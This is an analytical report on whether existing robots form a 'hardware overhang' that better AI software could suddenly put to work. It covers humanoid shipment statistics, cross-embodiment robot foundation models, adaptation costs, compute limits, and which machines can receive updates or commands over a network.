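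According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 percent went to service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

TechNode (2026) reports a similar total for the same period, about 19,100, but a very different breakdown, with more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" uses. Some of the difference may come from classification. A robot that a shopping mall rents for a dance show is arguably in commercial use, but Counterpoint would count it as entertainment. Figures from IDC (2026), a market research firm, are closer to Counterpoint's, with more than 85 percent of humanoid deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided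 tours.

Even IFR's narrower count probably overstates how many humanoids are at work. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data for AI models. This seems to conflict with IFR's claim to count only robots for uses beyond research. Perhaps IFR counts robots by the use their makers intended, while Bieller was describing what buyers did with them.

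Shipments have continued to rise. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports Counterpoint's figures of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters. With the 16,000 shipped in 2025, the total is about 54,000 in 21 months, or one humanoid for about every ninety industrial robots.

### Does hardware follow software?

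The main objection to the idea of a robotics hardware overhang is that nobody buys robots that software cannot use. A firm buys a robot if it expects the robot to earn back its price, which depends on the software available at the time. While the software is poor, few firms order robots and few factories build them. When it improves, orders rise and factories expand over several years. On this view, the stock of robots never gets far ahead of the software, so a software advance would sharply increase robot production, but there would be no idle fleet to put to work.

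Much of the market does behave this way. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2025) registered only 536 sales of home-care robots, which must cope with untidy rooms and frail people. Robots that clean floors, a job existing software can do, sell in the millions. Carmakers are among the first industrial customers for humanoids, but Bieller says their trials involve single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. The IFR lists the lack of a strong business case as one reason humanoids have not spread further.

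Investors have been similarly cautious, putting more money into robots that could already do commercial work than into humanoids. According to figures VerWey cites from the data service PitchBook, warehouse robotics companies raised $20.5 billion over five years and humanoid companies about $4.6 billion.

The objection assumes that a robot's useful abilities are the ones its buyer paid for. That is often wrong for factory arms.

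### Arms bought for scripted work

SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes how robots spot-weld car bodies. The panels have to be in exactly the right position, and the arm has to apply the same force for the same time at every weld, so engineers fix everything around the arm in place and script its movements.

An arm with six joints can reach almost any point within its range from almost any angle. A car plant might use only a few dozen of those positions, but it still gets the full range of movement because manufacturers can make one standard arm more cheaply than a special machine for each customer. The plant earns back the price by welding and gets the unused abilities at no extra cost. A surplus can therefore build up even though every buyer behaves as predicted in the objection.

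Many of these arms are also in electronics, metal and machinery, industries that would survive in Binder's pared-down economy, which makes only what it needs for its own growth. Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025 and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700. Together that is about half of China's installations.

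The surplus is less useful than the figure of five million arms might suggest, though. A welding arm ends in a welding tool, so someone would have to fit a gripper before it could pick anything up. It usually stands in an isolated cell because it can't adapt to people and could injure them. It is also busy welding car bodies, so if a new controller enabled it to assemble pumps, its owner would have to give up some welding or schedule the pump work for hours when the line is idle.

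Collaborative robots, or cobots, are a better fit. They are smaller arms that factories can use near people. Their motors are weaker, but makers add force sensors and extra cameras, and a worker can teach one a new motion by guiding it by hand or using a tablet. SemiAnalysis puts cobots at about 10 percent of annual industrial robot shipments, or some 60,000 a year at the 2025 rate. That is more than all the humanoids Counterpoint has counted since the start of 2025. Because cobots' share of shipments has been rising, the total stock probably includes fewer than half a million of them.

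### Robots bought because the software is missing

The objection fails more directly for robots that companies buy to create the missing software. A person operates the robot remotely, often hundreds of times for the same task, while it records camera images and joint movements. Developers then train a controller on the recordings. The buyer needs the robot years before the software is good enough to run it, and may want more recordings when the software is worse.

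This practice started small. SemiAnalysis recounts that Google once ran 14 robot arms for 3,000 hours to get reliable grasping, and that the system never left the laboratory. By 2025, data production accounted for 22 percent of the humanoid industry's revenue, compared with 17 percent from manufacturing and 6 percent from warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Several Chinese data centers for robot training use the Kuavo humanoid made by Leju Robotics.

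These machines are the clearest examples of an overhang, because they pass the teleoperation test for every task an operator completes through them. But there aren't many of them. If a fifth of the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 went to data production, that would be about 11,000. Purchases depend on research budgets, which would shrink if the recordings stopped producing better controllers.

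Entertainment brought in even more revenue, 26 percent. Gamers paid for graphics chips that later turned out to suit AI, but a humanoid that dances on stage is much less likely to suit factory work, because, as Lee pointed out, handling objects is much harder for a robot than dancing. The Chinese company NOETIX sells a humanoid called Bumi for less than $1,600, and according to Counterpoint, its designers concentrated on emotional interaction and mobility rather than the ability to do industrial or service tasks.

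### Subsidies and factories built ahead of orders

Governments can also pay part of the cost of robots, which lets companies make or buy them before they are profitable. Heffner credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago for China's success in modernizing its factories. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research toward physical uses, and Fortune describes "massive state support" for humanoid startups.

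SemiAnalysis thinks that China will deliberately oversupply the market, as it did with drones. DJI, based in Shenzhen, could get any part from a local factory within hours, while its American rival GoPro waited weeks for each new version of its Karma drone. DJI then flooded Western markets at low prices and now has more than 80 percent of the global commercial drone market. This is good evidence that Chinese companies can make hardware in enormous quantities. It does little to support the idea of an overhang, though, because customers bought DJI's drones for how well they flew with the software they already had.

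Chinese factories also seem willing to cut back on buying robots. Popa reports that installations in China's food and beverage industry fell by 37 percent in 2025 after rising by 86 percent the year before, and that textile installations fell by 92 percent. Buyers who only wanted to please the government would probably have bought more steadily. VerWey likewise attributes the very high number of robots per worker in South Korea and Singapore to economic need rather than government directives. Industrial policy has probably increased the number of robots in China, but there is little sign that it has filled ordinary factories with robots they can't use.

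Humanoid makers, by contrast, are openly preparing for demand that does not exist yet. In April 2026, IDC projected that several leading Chinese companies would reach an annual production capacity in the tens of thousands of humanoids that year. All makers together shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of the year, so if those production lines exist, some are probably underused. Tesla is converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid Optimus.

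Past deliveries have fallen short of plans, which is good reason to doubt such announcements. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would put a million robots into its factories by 2014. According to VerWey, it had deployed only 40,000 by 2016. Tesla planned to begin mass production of the third generation of Optimus in 2026, but HumanoidMegaHub's headlines in December said it would ship in 2027. Even Tesla's past deliveries are uncertain. Counterpoint's estimate of Tesla's market share, nearly 5 percent, implies almost 800 robots installed in 2025, while Omdia estimated a few hundred or fewer.

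The Chinese company UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for Walker S humanoids from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about a thousand humanoids of any kind in the first half of the year, but by the third quarter it had become the third-largest supplier, so it may still come close to its target.

Forecasts for the whole market have been both too high and too low. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, which would require 52,000 in the last three months. Morgan Stanley expected sales of around 28,000 in China, which now looks too low because Chinese manufacturers had already shipped about 18,500 worldwide by the end of June, according to TechNode. Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 worldwide is within reach. The companies that missed badly were mostly those predicting their own output. AGIBOT has shown that rapid growth is possible, shipping about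 9,700 humanoids in six months after making about 5,000 in all of 2025.

An underused factory would shorten the wait for new robots once better software arrived, much as spare chipmaking capacity helped AI companies after 2022. But it is not an overhang of robots, because the extra machines would still have to be built. Parts suppliers would also have to keep up. According to VerWey, nobody can yet mass-produce some of the parts humanoids need, including touch sensors, certain force sensors and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push.

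### Which machines have ability to spare

Despite their numbers, consumer robots would fail the teleoperation test for almost any new job. A robot vacuum cleaner with a brilliant operator could clean the floor somewhat better, but it still couldn't pick up a screwdriver. Most professional service robots would fail too. Of those sold in 2025, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. The next largest groups were hospitality robots and floor cleaners. The hospitality robots mostly guide visitors, provide information or carry a video screen.

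Some of Amazon's million robots are arms that pick up and sort items, and better control could plausibly extend the range of items they can handle. Others carry loads around the warehouse. Software can route these more efficiently, but they already do nearly everything a platform on wheels can do.

Drones have good mobility and vision and could take over some inspection work, but a human pilot can already use most of a drone's physical capabilities. Better software would mainly save the pilot's time.

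Heavy machines may have the largest surplus. Drivers already dig foundations with excavators, which shows that the machine's body can do the work. But drivers see the ground directly, so this is weaker evidence than if they did the job remotely through cameras. Only machines that already have suitable cameras and electronic controls count toward the overhang, and IFR's statistics don't cover them.

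Industrial arms have surplus strength, reach and precision, but most lack the sensors to use it outside a fixed routine. The strongest candidates for improvement through software alone are cobots and other arms that already have cameras and force sensors. Full-size humanoids in laboratories and data centers are also candidates, although there are only thousands of them. IFR's headline figure of five million includes arms with and without these sensors, so it is an upper limit on the number of factory robots that new software could improve without new parts.

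## Whether one software advance would work on many different machines

Robot arms that already have cameras and force sensors come from many makers, in many sizes and with many kinds of gripper. A better controller would quickly put these arms to work only if it could run most of them with little adjustment. Companies hope to achieve this with robot foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then used or adapted to control robots on many tasks.

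### From camera images to motor commands

In April 2026, the company Physical Intelligence released a robot foundation model called π0.7, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes. If someone tells a two-armed robot to peel vegetables, the model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with frames from the last few seconds. It also receives a list of every joint's position and a text prompt that gives the task, the next step ("pick up the peeler") and the desired speed and quality.

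All of this goes into a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, which had already learned from web data how images relate to words. A smaller network called the action expert then starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive commands. Each command normally gives a target position for every joint. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so 50 commands cover one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new set based on fresh images. A simple controller on the robot turns each target into force, pushing harder the further a joint is from its target.

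During training, the developers adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the commands in their recordings as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(A_i \mid O_i, P_i)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples. In example $i$, $A_i$ is the set of commands the robot carried out next, $O_i$ is the recent images and joint positions, and $P_i$ is the prompt. The formula doesn't refer to a particular robot, so in principle one model can learn from any machine with cameras and joints, as long as someone converts the recordings to a common format.

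A large model is often too slow to correct a slipping grip, but a plan such as "put the gasket in the bin" stays valid for several seconds. Developers therefore often pair a slow model that decides what to do next with a fast one that moves the joints. The company Figure does this in Helix, the model it built for its humanoids. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, the slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, while the fast part sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further layer of whole-body control, which the company trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments.

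π0.7 has a similar division. Every four seconds, or whenever the next step changes, a separate image model can generate a picture of what the cameras should show once the step is complete. This takes 1.25 seconds, and the arms keep moving in the meantime.

The slow part should transfer to a new body more easily than the fast part, because "open the drawer" is a sensible instruction for any robot with a gripper, but the joint angles needed to open it differ from robot to robot.

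### What changes with the body

A command to a robot arm needs one number for each joint, so a command for a six-joint arm is incomplete for a seven-joint arm. Even two six-joint arms can differ in length, in how far each joint turns and in which direction of rotation counts as positive, so a command that moves one arm to a cup could drive another into the table.

Grippers differ in width, grip strength and finger shape, which changes the best place to hold an object. Robots also take commands at different rates, so a set of 50 commands lasts one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots but two and a half seconds on an arm that takes 20 commands a second. Even two robots of the same model can need separate calibration if a technician mounted one camera a centimeter further left or a joint's zero point has drifted.

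Cameras and other sensors cause a more basic problem, because a new robot may lack the ones the model relies on. Helix 02 uses cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, which Figure introduced with its third humanoid, Figure 03, so an older body without them can't supply those inputs. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes how Figure has since scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel. The company wanted to protect its designs and avoid dismantling each machine, and it apparently didn't expect future software to make the old bodies worth keeping.

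A model can work around the differences between arms by commanding the gripper instead of the joints. It outputs a position and angle for the gripper, and geometry software for that robot calculates the joint angles. Dream-1, which the startup Dream Labs released in October 2026, works this way. According to *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), the drawback is that Dream-1 doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail if an obstacle is in the way or a joint reaches its limit. Ai and colleagues compared joint commands with gripper commands on their earlier models and found no clear advantage for either.

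### Training on many bodies at once

For years, most laboratories trained controllers on recordings from their own robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a group of academic laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment ("embodiment" is the field's word for a robot's body). Physical Intelligence's first model, π0 (October 2024), also combined data from several robots. Newer models do the same. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan that learned from 15,060 hours of recordings of 12 robot bodies.

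A model that has to predict commands for a dozen different arms does better if it learns what the recordings have in common, such as where to hold a cup. Memorizing the joint angles of one arm won't let it predict commands for the others.

An experiment by Physical Intelligence on π0.5, its 2025 model for wheeled robots with arms, supports this idea. With all its training data, the model succeeded in 83 percent of attempts at familiar kinds of task. Success fell to 67 percent when the company left out recordings of other robot types that it had used to train π0, and to 57 percent when it left out recordings that stationary robots had made in many homes. Recordings from different bodies clearly helped. The second set also covered more homes, so training on fewer places probably explains part of the larger drop.

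The research group Epoch AI describes other approaches in its 2026 survey of autonomous robots. Skild AI trains on simulations of many robot forms, and its controller can adapt to a jammed motor or a missing limb while the robot is running. This is a kind of transfer to a new body, although most of the robot's body stays the same. Generalist AI relies instead on large collections of recordings from real robots. Figure treats the human body as another source of data. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, Figure's dataset of human activity.

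### What Epoch AI's survey found

Epoch AI rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale, judging each by the best robot of any shape. It excluded robots that follow scripts or have remote operators.

| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
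| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the required abilities in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Companies use robots in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Companies use robots commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses, maneuvering underwater |

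Only one of the two tasks in production requires a robot to handle objects. Warehouses also suit robots unusually well because companies can design the space around them. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse picking and unloading robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Epoch AI didn't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day.

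Epoch AI considered transfer the main obstacle. Most demonstrations showed a robot trained on one task in one place, and Epoch AI advises readers not to assume a skill will transfer unless a test shows it. Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door and a lockbox with a key, but nobody had shown it working on other locks. Skild AI's robot put earphones into their charging case, also with no test on other objects. Laundry and bedroom tidying were the main exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's models had worked in unfamiliar homes.

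The survey also covers work similar to maintaining computers. A robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 model plugged power, USB and network cables into the front panel of a computer and unplugged them. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables with 99 percent reliability at human speed. But no robot had tried to connect cables inside a cramped PC case, a task closer to most repair work.

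Foundation models had one clear advantage in the survey. When the Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted foundation model with specialist models, each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the adapted model did as well or better on nearly every task. It still needed examples of each task, so the result shows that broad training is a good starting point, but not that it removes the need for adaptation.

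### Results since the survey

Epoch AI's survey covers Physical Intelligence's models up to π0.6, and later results have made parts of it out of date. The survey found no robot that could take a trash bag out of an indoor bin. π0.7 does this, puts in a new bag and returns the bin to its place. It can also slice a zucchini and peel vegetables, whereas people prepared the ingredients for the cooking robots in the survey.

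The most relevant result for existing robots is shirt folding. Ai and colleagues recorded most of their folding data on small, light robots with two arms. They then tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier, and on which nobody had recorded any laundry folding. π0.7 succeeded in folding shirts in 80 percent of attempts. The UR5e is a cobot, one of the groups of robots that software alone could plausibly improve.

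Ten experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, made three attempts each and succeeded 81 percent of the time. The model therefore matched skilled people on their first tries, which is an easier standard than matching an operator who has practiced on the same robot.

π0.7 also changed its technique to suit the bigger arms. Operators of the small robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model grasped it from straight above. In another task it put a shirt into a bag with one long arm, although in the recordings one short arm had held the bag open while the other put the shirt in.

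But π0.7's training data included other tasks on the UR5e, so only the combination of robot and task was new. π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time across such new combinations and new tasks, compared with more than 90 percent for many familiar tasks. The dataset is so large that Ai and colleagues can't always tell whether a task is new to the model.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA, went further by adapting a model, DreamZero, to a robot that was missing from its original training data. DreamZero predicts future video together with the movements that would produce it. The idea is that video contains information about how objects move, whichever body moves them. After training on 30 minutes of recordings from a new type of arm, the model could do tasks that were not in those recordings. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots*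 (2026), written by members of the same team, this used to take hundreds or thousands of hours of data from each robot.

Dream Labs says its model, Dream-1, needs no data from a new robot to control it. The company has shown Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and several real ones, including a PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years ago. Testers in cities from Jakarta to Paris connected their own machines and had them stack cups, fold a box and pick up a marker. This is the best evidence so far that one model can control many different bodies. However, the company chose which simulated attempts to show. In the reported evaluation, Dream-1 scored an average of 59 percent per task. It works only for two-armed robots with simple grippers and can't make a robot walk or use a hand with fingers.

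Figure's Helix 2.5 has the clearest trial counts, but its trials tested transfer to new places rather than new machines. In September 2026 the company sent Figure 03 humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical model that was not trained on human data succeeded in 9 percent.

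The scoring was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room test, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure. But Figure had trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalizes at all. That seems too strong given the gap between 9 and 56 percent, unless they mean that "generalize" should apply only to new tasks.

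| Model | What was new | New data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | The combination of task and robot | None for folding on that robot | 80% success at folding shirts |
| DreamZero | The robot | 30 minutes of recordings | Could do tasks outside those recordings |
| Dream-1 | The robot, tasks and places | None | 59% average score |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | None from the new homes | 56% success in 420 attempts |

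Epoch AI's finding that developers rarely demonstrate transfer is therefore out of date, at least for light household and tabletop work. But unreliable transfer still separates demonstrations from commercial use, as Epoch AI also found, because a robot that fails two times in five needs a person nearby.

### How much adaptation would still be sudden

An AI model that needed a little new data for each robot could still cause a sudden change. Suppose a million robots work in slightly different workplaces and each needs 30 minutes of new recordings. 3,000 people could finish those 500,000 hours of work in about a month. If each robot needed 200 hours, the same number of people would take more than 30 years. Either total would be much smaller if one set of recordings worked for every robot of the same model.

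So the reported drop from hundreds of hours to 30 minutes may matter more than the further drop to zero. But the calculation is optimistic because it leaves out travel, fitting cameras and safety checks. It also assumes that 30 minutes is enough for reliable work, which the DreamZero result doesn't establish.

Companies that sell robot foundation models still expect customers to adapt them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload recordings from their robots, use them to adapt a model, and run that model on the company's computers. Dream Labs offers a similar service for robots and tasks on which Dream-1 isn't good enough.

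### Language models as operators and engineers

General language models might shorten the time it takes to adapt software to a new robot, either by operating the robot directly or by doing the work of the engineers who set it up.

Language models have quickly become better at operating robots directly since Berman and colleagues' experiments, in which they failed at nearly all the kitchen tasks. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth version astonishingly good. But painting allows slow work and repeated attempts, while a robot that drops a part in a power station may not get another try.

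Some of the gains don't require a new model. 机器之心's *具身智能开始卷系统了* (2026) describes RoboFoundry, a system that keeps improving the software around a language model. RoboFoundry raised GPT-5.5's average success rate on EmbodiedBench, a set of robot tasks, from 56.9 to 72.7 percent without changing the model.

The engineering route may matter more for old factory arms. Binder pointed out that planning an arm's motions and connecting it to other equipment costs several times as much as the arm itself. A capable language model could read the arm's manual, write the program that links the arm to a controller, calibrate the cameras from test images and correct its own mistakes. Copies of the model could do this for hundreds of types of arm at the same time. An AI that is good at integrating robots could therefore release the overhang, even if no single controller worked on all of them.

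People can also teach a robot foundation model in words. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, one step at a time, and used the instructions to train a planner that could guide the model without human help. They did the same for several other new tasks. The planner did roughly as well as the human coach, and training it required no new recordings of movements. A language model could plausibly take over the coaching.

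Neither route removes all the physical work. Dream-1 needs a camera at the robot's head and one on each wrist, so someone has to fit them to a robot that lacks them. If a robot knocks a part onto the floor during a test, someone usually has to put it back.

### Onboard computers and remote control

Many robots can't run the newest models on their own computers. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 runs on an H100, an NVIDIA data center chip, and its image model uses four more. In *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), co-founder Quan Vuong says the company runs almost all its robot evaluations on a model in a remote data center.

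Controlling a robot remotely adds delay because images and commands have to cross the network. π0.7 also takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute a set of commands, depending on how many inputs it uses. To handle these delays, Physical Intelligence has the robot carry out the rest of its current commands while the model computes the next set. During training, the developers simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the new commands join smoothly onto the old ones. When computation takes the full 127 milliseconds, about 113 milliseconds remain for the network, which is often enough for a data center on the same continent.

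The robot can't react to anything unexpected during this delay. A hand moving at half a meter per second travels 12 centimeters in 240 milliseconds. That is tolerable when the robot is folding a shirt but dangerous when it is working next to a person. A legged robot could also fall over. The fastest parts of the control system, such as balance and emergency stops, therefore have to run on the robot itself.

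A large fleet would also need a lot of computing power. If π0.7 generates a new goal image every four seconds, the images take an average of 1.25 H100 chips per robot. Computing the movements takes about another quarter to two fifths of a chip, so a million robots would need roughly 1.5 million chips. Smaller models and better programs will probably lower that figure, and π0.7 can run without goal images, but after a software advance, chips could still run short before robot arms do.

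Running the model on board avoids the network, but many existing robots have old computers. Luo, Tie and Wang (2026), in *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization*, built a wheeled service robot around a retired Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. It still worked, but NVIDIA's newer software no longer supported it. They had to use old versions of some software, build other software themselves and write patches to run modern AI programs.

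Memory is another limit. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model the size of π0.7 takes up about 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the Xavier's 32. DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, would need 28 gigabytes and leave little room for anything else. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs a 62-billion-parameter model on some of its robots, and a model that size would need about 124 gigabytes. Even a model that fits may be too slow, since *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* describes considerable work just to get DreamZero to update its commands seven times a second.

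AI programs can also disturb motor control if both run on the same computer. In Luo and colleagues' first measurements, errors in the timing of motor commands were almost always below a quarter of a millisecond when the computer was otherwise idle, but reached about 50 milliseconds when AI programs were running. They haven't been able to reproduce an effect that large. Their remedy, a common one, is to have a separate small chip drive the motors. Factory arms usually have a dedicated motor controller already, so a remote or newly added computer could send it targets without taking over the fine timing.

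### A test for a general advance

A convincing test would run one unchanged model on robots and tasks that were both missing from its training data. Outsiders should choose them after training ends, because developers can't always tell what a huge dataset contains. The robots should include ordinary cobots and older factory arms with cameras, as well as the two-armed laboratory machines that most of these models run on. The tasks should include work with tools, cables and heavy parts.

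Before the test, experienced operators should try each task by remote control on the same robots. If they can't do a task, the model's failure at it is weak evidence about the software. The testers should also count every attempt and record every hour people spend on setup, including fitting cameras and collecting extra data.

The success rate a robot needs at each step depends on how many steps the job has. A robot that completes each step 98 percent of the time will finish a 20-step repair about two times in three, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Warehouse robots already exceed 99 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model also exceeds 99 percent, testers would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. Ideally they would do this on each type of robot, because a high average across all types could include poor results on the difficult ones.

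## Which machines can be updated and commanded over a network

Even a controller that passes such a test still has to reach the robots. Controllable hardware means machines that can receive new software or live commands over a network and have the sensors and computing to act on them. Four questions, asked in this order, sort the machines:

1. Does the robot have a network connection that reaches outside the site?
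2. Does its controller accept new software, or motion commands from another computer?
3. Does it have the sensors to work without a script?
4. Who has the authority to send the software or the commands?

A robot is included in the count only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. Authority determines how many people or companies have to agree before a whole fleet changes, but it doesn't affect the count.

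A robot that runs its own controller needs an update to use new software, but one that takes live commands from a data center may not, because the operator can change the model there.

### From the maker's server to the motors

Suppose a company has 2,000 wheeled robots with arms in its customers' warehouses, and its engineers have trained a better model to control them. They bundle the model with the code that prepares camera images for it and turns its output into motor commands, plus the settings and firmware (software built into parts such as cameras and motor drives) it needs. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating all of this as one unit, because a change to any safety-relevant part can invalidate earlier tests. Two robots given the same target position can press on an object differently if their motor controllers have different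 settings (Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, 2026).

The company then signs the bundle with a secret key. Each robot holds the matching public key and rejects the bundle if someone else made it or altered it on the way. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, lists signing among the defenses for update systems, along with protection against unauthorized returns to old versions and a check after installation.

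The robot also has to be able to run the new software. *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (Swanbeck, Salfity and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on three robots, in which each robot checks its processor type, free disk space and graphics memory before it loads anything.

Yang and colleagues recommend releasing the update in stages. In a shadow test, the new controller receives live camera images, but its commands don't reach the motors. Engineers compare its commands with the old controller's. This can expose a slow or erratic controller, but it can't show whether a new grip would have held the box, because the robot never tried it. The company therefore lets a small group of robots run on the new controller. It compares them with the others on success, unsafe actions, delay, human interventions and energy use, and then either updates the whole fleet or goes back to the old version.

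In one hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, new camera firmware leaves a robot's success rate at 96 percent but raises its 99th-percentile reaction delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the limit of 100. They would stop the release and restore the old software without waiting for an accident. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second while it approaches at 1 meter per second, the extra 56 milliseconds adds about 15 centimeters to the clearance they need.

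Going back to old software is harder on a robot than on a phone, because a robot arm may be holding a part inside a machine when the new controller fails. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a Franka Panda arm that restores the previous version and records the change. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) points out that a real arm may have to move to a safe position before the old version is restored, but the paper's simulated tests did not include this step.

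According to *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), robot operators use remote updates, but in a fragmented way, and staged release with reliable rollback across mixed fleets is still an open problem.

Testing in stages could take from a day to most of a year. In one example, Yang and colleagues use 1,000 trials near people to check that fewer than 1 percent include an unsafe action. A hundred robots that each work near people ten times a day would finish those trials in one day. If each robot met a particular hazard only once a month, the same robots would need ten months to test it 1,000 times.

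### An arm that needs a visit

A ten-year-old welding arm in a car plant, by contrast, can't be updated over the internet, because its controller is on a network with no route to it. To change the arm's program, the plant calls an integrator, a company that sets up robots for factories. The integrator's engineer stops the line, saves the old program, loads the new one through a laptop or the arm's handheld control panel, and runs the arm slowly to check its path. The engineer also checks the fence and the emergency stop before the line restarts.

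Swanbeck and colleagues write that adding a new capability to a robot by hand often takes hours of expert work. Their system cuts this to minutes and doesn't need a developer, but in their demonstrations people still brought the software to the robots on USB drives, and someone had to package it in the right format beforehand. The system would shorten each visit to a robot, but someone would still have to go.

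Newer arms can be much more open to outside control. FANUC's *Accelerating Physical AI Implementation through Open Platforms* (2025) describes free software that lets an outside computer control the Japanese company's arms, from models that lift 3 kilograms to models that lift 2.3 tons. The software works through ROS 2, a widely used open-source system for connecting robot programs. The arm can take a command every millisecond, so it could easily keep up with the 50 commands a second that π0.7 sends to most robots.

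FANUC America's *Robot Operating System Interface (ROS 2)* lists only two series of controllers as compatible and also requires three software options on the robot's side. Older controllers may accept outside commands in other ways, but the new software may not work on them.

Few of these arms have gone to AI projects so far. Industrial News' *FANUC links Google AI to robotics* reports that FANUC has shipped more than 1,000 robots for these projects since December 2025. Factories install about 600 times that many industrial robots in a year.

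### How many arms are online

FANUC's monitoring service, Zero Down Time, collects data from robot arms and predicts breakdowns. It covered more than 16,000 robots in the car industry by 2018 (Robotics and Automation News, 2018). FANUC (2025) gives a total of more than 40,000 for July 2025, the same figure it gave for October 2024. The company had made more than 400,000 robots by January 2016 (Robotics and Automation News, *Industrial robots*, 2016) and has continued making them since, so the service probably covers less than a tenth of FANUC's working robots.

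Even the robots on the service may not accept remote commands. FANUC offers one version that keeps all data inside the factory, with no outside connection. For the other, FANUC America's *ZDT (Zero Down Time)* describes the cloud link as "outbound only", so an arm can report a worn gear without accepting outside commands. But robots that don't use the service may have another connection. The figure of 40,000 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for FANUC's controllable arms.

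There seems to be no worldwide count of robots that can be controlled over a network, and IFR's headline totals don't separate connected robots from isolated ones. The connected share will probably grow, since IFR (2026) calls merging factory machinery with ordinary computer networks the foundation of digital manufacturing.

The table gives the likely answers for each class of machine. They are judgments based on how these machines usually work, and individual models differ.

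| Machines | Connected beyond the site? | Accept new software or outside commands? | Sense enough to work without a script? | Who usually has authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older factory arms | Rarely | Mostly through an integrator on site | Rarely | The factory |
| Recent factory arms | Some, often only for monitoring | Many, with extra software options | Only with added cameras | The factory |
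| Cobots | Some | Usually | Often, if they have cameras | The owner, with updates from the maker |
| Warehouse robots | Usually, through a fleet management system | Yes | Yes, but many can only carry loads | The fleet's operator or maker |
| Humanoids | Usually | Yes | Yes | The maker, or the laboratory that owns them |
| Household robots | Often | Yes, from the maker | Enough to move around | The maker, if the owner allows updates |
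| Drones | Often, through a phone or controller | Yes | Yes, for flight | The owner, with updates from the maker |
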